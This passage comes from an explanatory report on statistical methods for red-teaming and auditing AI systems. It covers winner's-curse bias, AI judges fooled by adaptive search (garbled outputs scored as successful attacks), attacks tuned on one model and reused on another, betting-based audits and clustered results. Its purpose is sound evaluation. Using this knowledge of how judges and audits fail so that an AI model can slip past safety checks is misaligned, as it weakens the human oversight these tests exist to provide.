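Errors of this size can reverse a decision. In one case, a model scored 19.6% with its default prompt. The best tuned prompt had an observed score of 21.4%, which made tuning look worthwhile, but by the researchers' reference measure, tuning slightly lowered the model's performance, to 19.3%.

The paper's own method, SIREN, repeatedly splits the questions in two. It uses one part to weight the shortlisted prompts and the other to score the weighted mix. Its average error was at most about 0.2 points. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the error is measured against the average result SIREN itself would give if the questions were redrawn many times.

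Luck may not explain the whole gap of 1.0 to 1.9 points, because the reference gives some weight to weaker prompts on the shortlist, and the best prompt could beat it on merit. Xu and colleagues also chose the best prompt using some of the questions and scored it on the rest, which removes the benefit of luck. Those scores were still 1.6 to 1.7 points above the reference with one search method, but within about 0.4 points of it with the other.

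Chen and Li measured the winner's curse more directly by comparing a selected model's score on the questions used to select it with its score on a separate test. In their main studies, keeping the best of several versions, as developers usually do, inflated the winner's measured accuracy by 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points.

The study also examined what happens when a developer reuses the winner's inflated score to judge an update. The developer subtracts the old version's score from the new one's, so the inflation lowers the update's measured gain. Reuse made updates look 1.1 to 1.8 points less beneficial than they were. It therefore tends to prevent false upgrades but sometimes leads the developer to reject a real improvement. It also saves money because the developer runs only the new version on the old questions, so 256 evaluations give 256 comparisons instead of 128.

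Chen and Li prove that their test accepts a useless or harmful update at most 5% of the time. The proof requires the developer to fix the update plan without looking at the selection results. It allows the models' answers to the same question to be related in any way, but the questions themselves must be independent, so it wouldn't apply to attempts clustered by user.

Whether the comparison is biased against the new version or in its favor also depends on what the developer selected. If the developer keeps the version with the fewest successful attacks and compares a new version with those same results, the new version faces an unfairly hard target. The target is unfairly easy if the developer instead collects the attacks that did best against the old version, as in the example of the useless safeguard.

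### A search can exploit the judge's mistakes

A judge that is accurate on single responses can be very unreliable when a tester needs only one success among many attempts. Suppose it wrongly scores 1% of harmless responses as successful attacks, and its errors are independent. The formula for repeated attempts then gives about a 63% chance of at least one false success in 100 harmless responses. Nguyen and colleagues make the same calculation for 50 responses and get 39.5%.

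Whether the judge's errors are independent matters as much as whether real successes are independent over repeated attempts. If the judge is always wrong about 1% of requests and never about the others, only 1% of requests will have a false success, however many responses the tester collects. Real judges probably fall somewhere between this case and fully independent errors.

False successes also matter more when real ones are rare:

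measured rate = (share of real successes detected × true rate) + [false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)].

If the true success rate is 0.5%, and the judge detects 90% of real successes but also counts 1% of failures as successes, the measured rate is about 1.4%. More than two thirds of the reported successes are false positives.

Adaptive search can make this much worse by favouring responses that the judge wrongly scores as successful. Suppose a system never produces a harmful response, but 5% of its responses are odd in some way, such as garbled text. The judge scores a fifth of these as successful and makes no other errors, so its overall false-positive rate is 1%. A search that follows the judge's scores will move towards prompts that produce garbled text. Once 90% of the responses are garbled, the measured success rate is 18%, although the system is as safe as before and the judge's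 rules haven't changed. Checking the judge's accuracy on ordinary responses would not predict this increase.

Using the judge to decide when to stop creates a different problem, because a false success can end a search that would have found a real one. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of real success, and the judge flags every real success and 1% of failures. If each search stops at the first flagged response or after 100 attempts, the judge flags a response in 87% of searches. Only about 44% of searches end with a real success, whereas 63% would have found one if the tester had checked each flagged response and continued after the false ones.

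Several studies show how much judges disagree, although they don't track how a search drifts. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attack methods and found that one ranked first under a keyword check, with a success rate of 96.0%, but last under an AI judge with written criteria, at 2.7%. They reviewed 50 of that method's final responses from one model and found that 31 only repeated the request in English without answering it. The keyword check counted these as successes because they contained no refusal phrases. The researchers acknowledge that the model behind their AI judge also helped to guide some of the attacks, which could have favoured those attacks in the final scores. They recommend using a separate judge for the final evaluation where possible.

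The problem also affects widely used software. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, an open-source tool that runs many kinds of attack on a model and reports a success rate for each. They gave the same responses to Garak's own evaluators, most of which follow fixed rules, and to an AI judge. The verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six of those categories. Reported success rates could vary by up to 33% in either direction, depending on the evaluator.

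The evaluators disagreed on 97% of responses in one category and 1.3% in another. Two judges guessing at random would disagree half the time, so the 97% rate suggests that the evaluators were applying nearly opposite definitions of success. A tester could use such a comparison to decide which categories need a better judge before starting a search, but judges that agree on a fixed set of attacks may still disagree on the unusual responses that a search may find.

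### Attacks built for one model are an unfair test of another

Testers often save time by developing attacks against one model and running the successful ones on others. This puts the first model at a disadvantage, because the testers kept only attacks that had worked on it.

Suppose models A and B are equally vulnerable, and each falls to 10% of a large pool of attacks. The correlation between their results on the same attack is 0.5. Among the attacks that work on A, the share that also work on B is

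0.1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 55%.

If a tester built the collection from attacks that beat A, A's rate would be 100% and B's would be 55%. Using attacks that beat B instead would reverse the two rates. If the tester drew half of the collection from the attacks that beat each model, both rates would be 77.5%. The comparison would then be fair, but both rates would still be far above 10%.

Rerunning the collected attacks on A would remove some of the luck from its score, because some attacks that worked once will fail the second time. A would still be at a disadvantage, because the testers also tailored those attacks to its weaknesses, and B may have different weaknesses that nobody has looked for. The injection contest reduced this kind of imbalance in its reruns by capping the number of attacks from each pairing of model and scenario.

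The same problem affects comparisons between a model and its successor. If the developer trained the new version to resist the old attacks, a low success rate shows that the training worked on those attacks, but an attacker who adapts to the new version might succeed much more often. Old attacks are still useful for checking whether known weaknesses have returned and for estimating the risk from attackers who only copy published methods.

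Implementation details can also bias the comparison. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports results for one automated attack on one model, run with several reasonable implementations. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on choices such as how the software formatted the conversation and how precisely it stored the model's parameters. Leaving out the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, reduced it to 47%. If testers set up an attack carefully for one model and reuse it on another with the wrong format, the second model may look safer only because the attack isn't working properly.

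Beyer and colleagues also point out that researchers often test only a subset of a published dataset, sometimes as few as 40 prompts, and may favour harder examples without explaining how they chose them. If they judged difficulty by one model's results, the subset can bias the comparison for or against that model, just as a set of attacks built against it would.

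## Which methods stay valid when tests adapt to earlier results?

Adaptive testing can find failures that a fixed plan would miss, but it can also bias the measured failure rate and make false rejections more common. The simplest way to avoid both problems is to keep the search for failures separate from the measurement of their rate.

### Search first, then measure on fresh data

A tester can search in any way, freeze what the search found, and then measure it on data that played no part in the search. The tester also has to fix the scoring rule, the number of new attempts and the analysis beforehand. Suppose a team settles on one attack, tries it once in each of 60 new scenarios drawn at random from a long list, and succeeds in 15. The success rate is 25%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 16% to 37%. The interval is valid however the team found the attack, because none of the 60 results influenced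 the choice.

What the second rate means depends on what was fresh.

| What is new in the second test | What the second rate estimates |
|---|---|
| Only the random seeds | How reliably the attack works in the same scenario |
| The scenarios | How well the attack carries over to similar scenarios |
| The users, who are all given the attack | How well other people can use it |
| The users, who all search from scratch | How often this kind of search succeeds |

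None of these is the failure rate in ordinary use, because ordinary users don't send the frozen attack.

*More Programs or More Rolls?* (2026) uses fresh repeats to compare several programs built around language models on 386 mathematics tasks, with three runs of each. It uses two of the runs to select the best program for each task and the best single program overall, then scores both choices on the remaining run. The runs then swap roles. Since the tasks stay the same, the result applies to new runs of those tasks and not to new tasks.

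*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) examines whether AI models that label texts fall back on memory when a text lacks the necessary evidence. The researchers specified 30 predictions and tested them on held-out clusters, where 29 were confirmed after an adjustment for multiple tests. The remaining effect was 0.216 in the full sample but only 0.152 in the held-out clusters, where it was no longer significant after the adjustment. Its held-out interval ran from 0.045 to 0.262, so the effect may well be real.

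A fresh test of one attack doesn't show how well another search would do. Xu and colleagues distinguish the attack that happened to win from the procedure that produced it. If three teams search independently and their frozen attacks succeed on 40%, 5% and 0% of fresh attempts, the procedure's average is 15%. More fresh attempts by the first team would only make the 40% estimate more precise, because estimating the procedure's average requires more searches.

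If the team improves its attack after seeing the 60 results, it needs new scenarios to measure the improved version, because a sample is no longer fresh once it has influenced the attack.

### Betting against a hypothesis

Testing by betting lets a tester draw a conclusion from the adaptive search itself. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against a hypothesis, at odds that are fair or unfavourable if the hypothesis is true. A large profit is then evidence that the hypothesis is false.

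Suppose the hypothesis is that each attempt has at most a 10% chance of failure, whatever happened earlier. (A failure here means that the system behaved badly, so the attack worked.) One possible bet doubles the tester's money after a failure and multiplies it by 8/9 otherwise. At a failure rate of exactly 10%, the bet is fair:

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1.

At any lower rate, the tester loses money on average. The table follows the bet through eight attempts.

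| Attempt | Result | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No failure | 0.89 |
| 2 | Failure | 1.78 |
| 3 | Failure | 3.56 |
| 4 | No failure | 3.16 |
| 5 | Failure | 6.32 |
| 6 | Failure | 12.64 |
| 7 | No failure | 11.24 |
| 8 | Failure | 22.47 |

To limit the chance of a Type I error to α, the tester rejects the hypothesis when the money reaches 1/α. For a 5% test, the threshold is 20, so the tester can reject after the eighth attempt.

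The threshold works because no stopping rule can make a fair game profitable. If the hypothesis is true, the tester's expected money is at most 1, whenever they stop. If a tester who stops on reaching 20 got there more than 5% of the time, their expected money would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. This result is called Ville's inequality. The running total is called an e-process, a measure of evidence that is never negative and whose expected value under the hypothesis is at most 1 at any stopping time. A test is anytime-valid if its limit on false positives holds whenever the tester stops.

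The tester can use earlier results to choose the next scenario, change the size of the bet or stop. But they have to fix each bet before seeing its result, and they can't leave out losing bets.

A more general version of the bet multiplies the money by

1 + λ × (result − 0.1),

where the result is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The tester chooses λ, the size of the bet, between 0 and 10. The example uses λ = 10/9. At λ = 10, a single attempt without a failure would lose everything.

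The best bet size depends on the true failure rate. With λ = 10/9, the money typically reaches 20 after about 24 attempts if the true rate is 30%, 67 if it is 20%, and nearly 800 if it is 15%. A smaller bet designed for a 15% rate would reduce that last figure to about 245.

### Two hypotheses for one audit

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, whose definition of a failure mode appeared in the previous section, use betting to test two opposing hypotheses during an adaptive audit:

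- The model's hypothesis is that it has no failure mode, meaning no sizeable group of inputs (at least 5% of use, for example) with an average score below the minimum.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that their strategy will find a failure. Within a budget of m attempts, it will reach groups that score below the minimum, and it will choose only such groups from then on.

The auditor has found a failure mode if the model's hypothesis is rejected, and the system has passed this particular audit if the auditor's hypothesis is rejected. If the money reaches the threshold in neither test, the audit is inconclusive. The two hypotheses can't both be true, so the auditor can test each at the 5% level without raising the overall chance of a false rejection above 5%.

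The simplest test of the model's hypothesis uses a fixed bet like the one above. A more flexible version sizes each bet using the failure rate estimated from earlier results. Zhou and colleagues also divide the initial money between bets that start at different times, because an auditor may need many attempts to find a weak group, and a single bet that starts immediately would lose money during the search.

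A test of the auditor's hypothesis uses bets that win when the system does well. This test can't usefully begin before attempt m, the last in the strategy's budget, because a strategy that will find a failure on that attempt can have the same results until then as one that never will. Zhou and colleagues prove that an anytime-valid 5% test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a false auditor's hypothesis before attempt m.

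The auditor then needs enough attempts without a failure to reach the threshold. If the bet multiplies the money by 0.95/0.9 after each attempt without a failure and halves it after a failure, reaching the threshold of 20 takes at least 56 attempts. With a budget of 40, the system couldn't pass until about attempt 95. A larger budget makes the audit more demanding. Zhou and colleagues suggest a higher budget for high-risk uses or rarer failures, or one that matches the number of cases a typical user might try.

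Their guarantee requires the auditor to draw each case at random from the chosen group. A chemist who writes the hardest possible chemistry questions isn't drawing at random from the chemistry questions people ask. If the system fails on those questions, the chemist has found a real weakness, but it may affect far less than 5% of use. Zhou and colleagues accept this limitation for audits that generate their own cases.

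### What the audit experiments found

The first experiment used the 448 questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test with 187 questions on chemistry, 142 on biology and 119 on physics. Zhou and colleagues simulated the answers so that they knew where the failures were. They set the minimum accuracy at 85% and kept accuracy in biology and physics at or above it.

| Simulated system | Accuracy on chemistry, depending on educational level |
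|---|---|
| Large weakness | 25% to 40% |
| Medium weakness | 50% to 75% |
| Small weakness | 60% to 77% |
| No weakness | 92% to 96% |

Each setting had 100 simulated audits, with a budget m of 40 and at most 250 questions per audit. The adaptive auditor was a set of small neural networks that learned from each result which questions the system was likely to get wrong. In some audits it chose from the existing questions, and in others from questions generated by a language model.

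The adaptive auditor found failures much more often than auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan. It did best when it also adjusted its bets and split its stake across starting times. An auditor who knew the weak group in advance could reject the model's hypothesis after only 15 to 25 questions. No method reported a failure mode in the system that had none. The results were similar with budgets of 10 and 70.

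The second experiment audited a real system that uses a language model to extract social information, such as a patient's housing situation, from clinical notes. Human experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall and 58% to 100% of the time in individual categories. Eleven categories fell below the minimum acceptable agreement of 83%.

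Zhou and colleagues ran 40 audits of up to 400 comparisons each, with the first 20 chosen at random. The adaptive auditor learned to sample weak categories more often (the correlation between a category's accuracy and its sampling frequency was −0.84). The most flexible betting method again found failures most often, except when an auditor knew some of the weak categories in advance.

The 2,268 comparisons come from only 81 notes, and a badly written note could cause errors in several categories at once. All 40 audits drew on those same notes, so the audits show how well the method searches this dataset, but not how much its conclusions would vary with new notes. For example, agreement on mental health was 79%, below the minimum. With 81 notes, the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 88%, so the system might meet the minimum for that category on notes in general.

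The experiments also show why passing a weak audit isn't evidence of robustness. In the first experiment, auditors with a fixed plan often passed systems that had a failure mode. These verdicts were technically correct, since the auditors' strategies would not have found the failure mode.

Suppose a system fails 60% of the time for a group that makes up 5% of use, and 2% of the time for everyone else. Its overall failure rate is 4.9%. An auditor who samples from all use and allows a failure rate of up to 10% would typically pass the system about 170 attempts after the budget ends, despite the 60% failure rate in the smaller group.

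Zhou and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows, provided the strategy would eventually home in on a failing group if one existed. Some automated strategies have this property in theory, but it would be hard to show that a human red team has it.

### Estimating a rate with known probabilities

A tester can also use adaptive tests to estimate the average failure rate in use. This requires choosing each test at random and recording the probability of choosing it. The tester then gives each result the weight

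weight = share of use / probability of selection.

The earlier example had two equally common scenarios with failure rates of 2% and 8%. Giving 90% of the attempts to the scenario with the 8% rate raised the measured rate from 5% to 7.4%. Weighting brings it back to 5%. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 attempts.

| Scenario | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
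| Stronger | 2 of 100 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 10 |
| Weaker | 72 of 900 | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 40 |
| Total | 74 of 1,000 | | 50, or 5% |

*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) shows that this works even if the selection probabilities change after every result, provided that the tester sets them before drawing the next test. Every scenario that occurs in use must also have some chance of being selected.

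Weighting removes the bias but can make the estimate less precise.

| Probability of choosing the weaker scenario | Standard error after 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 points |
| 67% | 0.65 points |
| 90% | 0.83 points |
| 99% | 2.28 points |

Slightly favouring the weaker scenario improves precision here, but heavily favouring it makes the estimate worse. If the tester chooses the weaker scenario with 99% probability, they expect only about ten attempts at the stronger one, each with a weight of 50.

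In active testing, researchers choose which benchmark questions to score. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted estimator that is unbiased when the tester draws questions without replacement. The average over a random sample is also unbiased, so any advantage of active testing comes from lower variance. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) estimates the average over a fixed pool of questions, not over the wider population of similar questions.

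Predictions can reduce the variance further. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, use the results of earlier models to predict how a new model will do on each question. After each answer, they calculate

estimate = average prediction + (result − prediction for this question) / (N × probability of selection),

where N is the number of questions. The final estimate is the average of these values.

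Suppose there are 1,000 questions and the average predicted failure rate is 6%. The tester selects a question with probability 0.004, and the predicted chance of failure on it is 30%. A failure gives an estimate of 6% + 70%/4, or 23.5%, and a success gives 6% − 30%/4, or −1.5%. On average, these weighted corrections cancel out if the 30% is accurate and remove the resulting bias if it's wrong. Wu, Nair and Candès also reserve part of the probability for uniform random selection, so that no question's chance of being selected becomes too small.

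Weighting doesn't remove clustering, so if the same user produced many of the results, the tester still has to calculate the error bar from users' weighted totals.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

An ordinary interval around a weighted estimate is valid only if the sample size was chosen in advance. To stop early, the tester needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with, say, a 95% probability that all of them contain the true rate. The tester can build one by making hypothetical bets against every possible rate and keeping the rates for which the money has never reached 20 times the starting stake.

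*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) combines this method with weighted results and finds that very small selection probabilities slow it down. A rarely chosen question has a huge weight, so the tester has to keep bets small to prevent a single result from taking the betting balance below zero. With 500 equally likely questions, the largest allowed bet against a rate of 10% is λ = 0.91. If the least likely question has only a hundredth of that probability, the limit falls to about 0.01. In the paper's simulations, choosing questions uniformly at random often worked as well as more elaborate rules and sometimes better.

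A random order is especially useful when testers compare several versions of a system on a fixed set of tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, study programs that repeatedly propose edits to themselves and keep an edit only if it does well enough. Their method, BranchCert, runs the current program and the edited versions on the tasks in the same random order. It stops when it can accept one edit or conclude that none is good enough, and it reports no decision if the budget runs out first. It uses each result for the current program in every comparison, so testers don't have to rerun that program for each edit.

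BranchCert also uses results from earlier rounds to predict the remaining results. In six recorded series in which a language model rewrote its own instructions, BranchCert reached every verdict without error, using an average of 19.4% of the possible runs. A method that assumed only that each unseen score was between 0 and 1 needed 39.9%.

The guarantee holds only if Wang and colleagues fix the predictions before drawing the random order, and if a program's score on a task doesn't depend on when the tester runs it. The second condition rules out human attackers who learn as they go. The verdict applies only to the tasks in the set.

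### One overall rate or one for each scenario

Testers monitoring several scenarios must decide whether each one needs its own guarantee. Hait compares two designs. A pooled design produces one confidence sequence for the overall average, weighting scenarios by shares of use fixed in advance. A stratified design keeps a separate sequence for each scenario and combines them.

In a simple case with J equally important scenarios, the stratified interval for the overall average is at least √J times as wide as the pooled one. With nine scenarios, it is at least three times as wide, and reaching the same precision takes at least nine times as many attempts. The interval is wider because the tester adds up nine separate margins of error, which must all be valid at once. Unequal scenarios would change the ratio.

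The stratified design is worth using despite this drawback if the developer will publish a rate for each scenario or doesn't yet know how common each will be in use. Otherwise, the simplest choice is the pooled design with scenarios sampled in proportion to use, which needs no weights.

The two designs also divide attempts among scenarios differently. If all scenarios have similar variance and cost, a fixed-size test of the overall rate should sample them in proportion to use. For the narrowest stratified interval, the number of attempts in each scenario should instead be roughly proportional to its share of use raised to the power 2/3. A scenario eight times as common as another then gets only four times as many attempts.

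### Estimating very rare outputs

Some harmful outputs are so rare that a tester might generate thousands of responses without seeing one. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate their probability by spending more effort on responses that seem to be heading towards one. The method works as follows:

1. Start many responses to the same prompt and give them equal weights that add up to 1.
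2. Pause partway through and group the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in the rare output.
3. Give each group about the same number of continuations by copying some responses and dropping others at random. Share the group's total weight equally among its continuations.
4. Repeat these steps until the responses are complete, then add up the weights of those that contain the rare output.

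Suppose 98 of 100 unfinished responses look ordinary and two look suspicious. The tester generates 50 continuations from each group. The suspicious continuations have a total weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each. If five of them end in the harmful output and none of the ordinary ones do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%, although 5% of the final responses were harmful.

The estimate is unbiased no matter how the tester forms the groups, but poor groups make it very imprecise. Liu and colleagues tested the method on a small story-writing model that rarely produced toxic text. Direct sampling produced 13 toxic stories in 1,048,576 responses, a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. With 14,336 samples per run, the version of the method that came closest to this figure averaged 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ over repeated runs.

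The near-perfect match is partly luck, because both figures are uncertain. Estimates from single runs had a standard deviation of 2.07 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the probability itself. This version grouped early text by the model's internal activity and later text by a toxicity score. By Liu and colleagues' measure, it needed about half as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision. With random groups, 91% of runs found no toxic stories, and the method needed more than five times as many samples as direct sampling.

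The samples come from the original model, so a tester can reuse them if the definition of harm changes. Methods that push the model towards one kind of harm may miss outputs that a broader definition would include. When Liu and colleagues broadened the definition in a test with another prompt, two such methods underestimated the probability of harm under the new definition by about 60%, while most weighted ensemble versions were within 3%.

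The result applies to one prompt, so estimating a rate for users in general would also require a sample of the prompts they send. The most effective groupings also used the model's internal activity, which outside testers often can't see.

### Human red teams rarely know their probabilities

Software can record the probability of choosing each test, but a person who thinks of an attack can't say how likely they were to think of it. Some inputs that real users send may also never occur to that person, and weighting the results can't correct for inputs that had no chance of being selected.

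Organisers can randomise some of the choices instead. For example, they could assign participants to scenarios at random, with known probabilities, and let them attack as they like. They could also give weak scenarios more participants as results come in. Weighting would then correct for how the organisers divided the effort, but the rate would still apply only to the attacks these participants chose to make. Extending it to a wider population would require a representative sample of attackers.

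### Betting once per user

A test that allows for adaptation can still fail when the results are clustered. Suppose half of users elicit failures on 18% of their attempts and the other half on 2%. The average over users is exactly 10%, so a developer's claim that it is at most 10% is true. The clustering is weak, with ρ about 0.07.

A tester picks one user at random and bets on each attempt as before. The tester's money doubles after a failure and is multiplied by 8/9 otherwise. The table shows the expected money.

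| Attempts by the user | If the user's rate is 18% | If the user's rate is 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.34 | 0.39 | 1.37 |
| 50 | 71 | 0.01 | 35 |

After one attempt, the expected money is 1, as it should be. After 50, it is about 35, so the 5% guarantee no longer holds. If a user with an 18% rate keeps going indefinitely, the money will eventually reach 20. The tester would therefore reject the developer's true statement about half the time.

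The bet is fair only if each attempt has at most a 10% chance of failure given all earlier results. Once this user has elicited one failure, their next attempt has a 16.4% chance of eliciting another, because they probably belong to the more successful half of users. The tester would have good evidence that this user's rate is above 10%, but almost no evidence about the average user's rate.

Betting once per user restores the guarantee. Each user makes a fixed number of attempts, and the tester then multiplies the money by

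1 + λ × (user's failure rate − 0.1).

With λ = 10/9, a user with nine failures in 50 attempts multiplies the money by 1.09, and a user with one failure multiplies it by 0.91. The average multiplier is 1, however strongly each user's attempts are related. The tester can stop after any user and use earlier users' results to set the next bet. But the next user has to come from the same population, so recruiting friends of the most successful attackers would invalidate the guarantee.

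The drawback is that 50 attempts by one user now count as a single bet. If the two kinds of user had rates of 36% and 4%, for an average of 20%, the tester would typically need about 33 users to reject the 10% hypothesis. A larger bet of λ = 4 would reduce this to about 14.

If users work together, the tester should bet once per campaign. To keep testing the average over users, the tester subtracts 0.1 from each member's failure rate, adds up the results and multiplies the total by λ. The tester has to keep λ small enough that the largest possible campaign can't push the money below zero, so λ can be at most 2 for campaigns of up to five users.

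*Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (Lindon, 2026) adapts the cluster-robust standard error in a similar way. The analyst updates the interval only when a cluster is complete, using the usual estimate and clustered standard error but a larger multiplier. For the 40 users in the running example, the multiplier rises from about 2.0 to at least 3.2, so being able to check after every user makes the interval about 1.6 times as wide.

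The analyst has to choose in advance a setting that makes the interval narrowest near a planned number of clusters. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), which applies Lindon's method to survey experiments, warns that the guarantee no longer holds if the analyst chooses this setting after seeing the data.

Lindon's general method is also only approximate. It assumes that clusters are independent draws from one population, and its error guarantee applies only when monitoring begins after many clusters, not after the first few users. The proof also doesn't cover data in which a few users are so active that cluster totals have infinite variance.

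## How many users or campaigns does a safety claim need?

Suppose a developer records 1,000 attempts to break a system and none succeeds. If 1,000 unconnected people made one attempt each, the upper limit the developer can claim for the success rate is about 0.3%. If 40 people made 25 attempts each, the limit is probably closer to 1%, and it could be higher if those people differ a lot.

### The rule of three

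If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of a clean result (no successes in n attempts) is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 1,000 independent attempts, the limit is 0.3%. This limit is one-sided, so it is a little lower than the upper end of a two-sided interval. With 40 clean users, for example, the one-sided limit on the share of users who would succeed is 7.2%, compared with the two-sided 8.8% given earlier.

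*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the exact formula to detectors of AI-written text. To show that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of human-written documents, an auditor needs to test 2,995 of them without a false alarm. The auditor has to fix this number in advance. Documents that share an author or a prompt may not be independent.

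Fixing the number in advance matters because teams often patch a system after a failure and start again. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.3% and the patches do nothing. Each run of 1,000 independent attempts has a 5% chance of producing no failures, so a team that allows itself ten runs has a 40% chance of getting at least one such run. If the team reports only that run, readers will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

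### A clean result from 40 users

Now suppose that the 40 users' success rates follow a beta distribution with ρ = 0.2. Its parameters are α = 4p and β = 4(1 − p), because α + β = 1/ρ − 1. At an average rate of 0.3%, the beta formula for repeated attempts gives each user a 97.5% chance of getting through 25 attempts without a success, compared with 92.8% if attempts were independent. The chance that all 40 users have no success is therefore

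0.9752^40 ≈ 37%, instead of 0.9276^40 ≈ 5%.

A clean result is now weak evidence against a rate of 0.3%. The chance of a clean result falls to 5% only when the average rate reaches about 0.9%, so that is the new upper limit.

The limit rises because successes are concentrated in a few users. At a rate of 0.3%, 1,000 attempts produce three successes on average. In the beta model, users who succeed do so about three times on average, so we expect about one successful user per test. The chance of having no successful users is about e^(−1), or 37%.

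If we instead substitute the effective sample size, the design effect of 5.8 reduces 1,000 attempts to 172, and the formula for independent attempts gives a limit of 1.7%. This treats successes as if they came in groups of 5.8, which is the right size for a variance because a variance gives extra weight to users with many successes. But one success is enough to rule out a result of zero successes, so only the number of users with at least one success matters here. This is a good reason to model the dependence directly, as Kaur recommends.

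The beta distribution is itself an assumption. In the table, every row except the first has ρ = 0.2.

| How users differ | Chance of a clean result at 0.3% | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (ρ = 0) | 5% | 0.3% |
| A very few always succeed, and the rest share one low rate | 9% | 0.4% |
| Beta distribution | 37% | 0.9% |
| A few succeed about a fifth of the time, and the rest never | 55% | 1.5% |
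| Effective sample size of 172 | 60% | 1.7% |

If each user has a fixed success rate, any pattern with ρ = 0.2 gives a limit for this test within the range set by the second and fourth rows (0.4% to 1.5%). The figure from the effective sample size is therefore too cautious here.

The value of ρ matters even more. Under the beta model, the limit is 0.6% at ρ = 0.1, 2.0% at ρ = 0.5 and 7.2% at ρ = 1. Clean data can't help the tester choose between these values, because identical results leave no variation to divide between users and attempts. The tester has to get ρ from another source or report limits for several values.

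*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) took the second course after correcting a mistake. Its researchers looked for an event in 141 successful attacks on AI agents and never saw it. Early drafts treated the attacks as independent and gave an upper limit of 2.65% on the event's rate, but the attacks came from only nine test configurations. The corrected limit is 8.8% at ρ = 0.1, 27.1% at ρ = 0.5 and 41.7% at ρ = 1. The highest figure may be the most relevant, because the event depended on how each configuration was set up and repeating an attack added little or no information. The researchers had preregistered a target limit of 20% or lower and a minimum of ten configurations. At ρ = 1, ten equally large configurations would give a limit of 28%, and meeting the target would take 16.

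### Limits that need no value for ρ

The limit of 7.2% for 40 clean users holds for any ρ, provided the users are independent. Avoiding assumptions this way can make a test useless in practice. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined how many test results an AI judge could score without human review while keeping its error rate below a set limit. The seven datasets contained repeated attempts at the same tasks. Two strict methods, one of which kept a single attempt per task, approved no automation in any dataset, even one with 382 tasks. In a different dataset, a method that ignored the clustering approved 98% automation. When the researchers resampled that dataset's tasks, the error rate exceeded the limit 17.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

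Their own method resamples whole tasks and approved between 30% and 84% automation wherever the judge was good enough. In simulations with at least 20 tasks, its guarantee failed in at most 1% of trials. However, the method isn't suitable when no errors are observed, because it would treat that as proof of a zero error rate, even with only a handful of tasks, like the zero-width bootstrap intervals described earlier.

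### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

A decision-maker can't tell from an upper limit how likely the system is to be safe. In July 2026, Kaur proposed measuring the strength of a clean result by how far it shifts the odds between the hypotheses that the system is unsafe and that it is acceptably safe. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of an API security company. Such companies could benefit if developers relied more on expert attackers, but the mathematics is simple enough to check.

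Let q₁ be the chance that one trial draws harmful behaviour out of an unsafe system, and q₀ the same chance for a safe one. After n independent clean trials, the odds that the system is unsafe are multiplied by

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n.

Kaur applies this to fixed lists of prompts and assumes that the safe system's rate is half the unsafe system's. The table gives the number of independent clean prompts needed for three standards of evidence.

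| Unsafe system's rate | 95% upper limit below that rate | Odds cut by a factor of 10 | Odds cut by a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The right standard depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay would need the standard in the last column.

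The eight test suites that Kaur examined have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. A clean result on 520 prompts cuts the odds of a 1% failure rate by a factor of about 14, but the odds of a 0.1% failure rate by a factor of only 1.3. Safety benchmarks can provide very little evidence about rare failures but good evidence about common ones, so Kaur rejects the view that they are close to worthless.

A test can support a safety claim even if one attack succeeds. If exactly one of the 520 prompts succeeds, the odds that the success rate is 1% rather than 0.5% still fall by a factor of about seven, because a 1% rate would produce about five successes on average.

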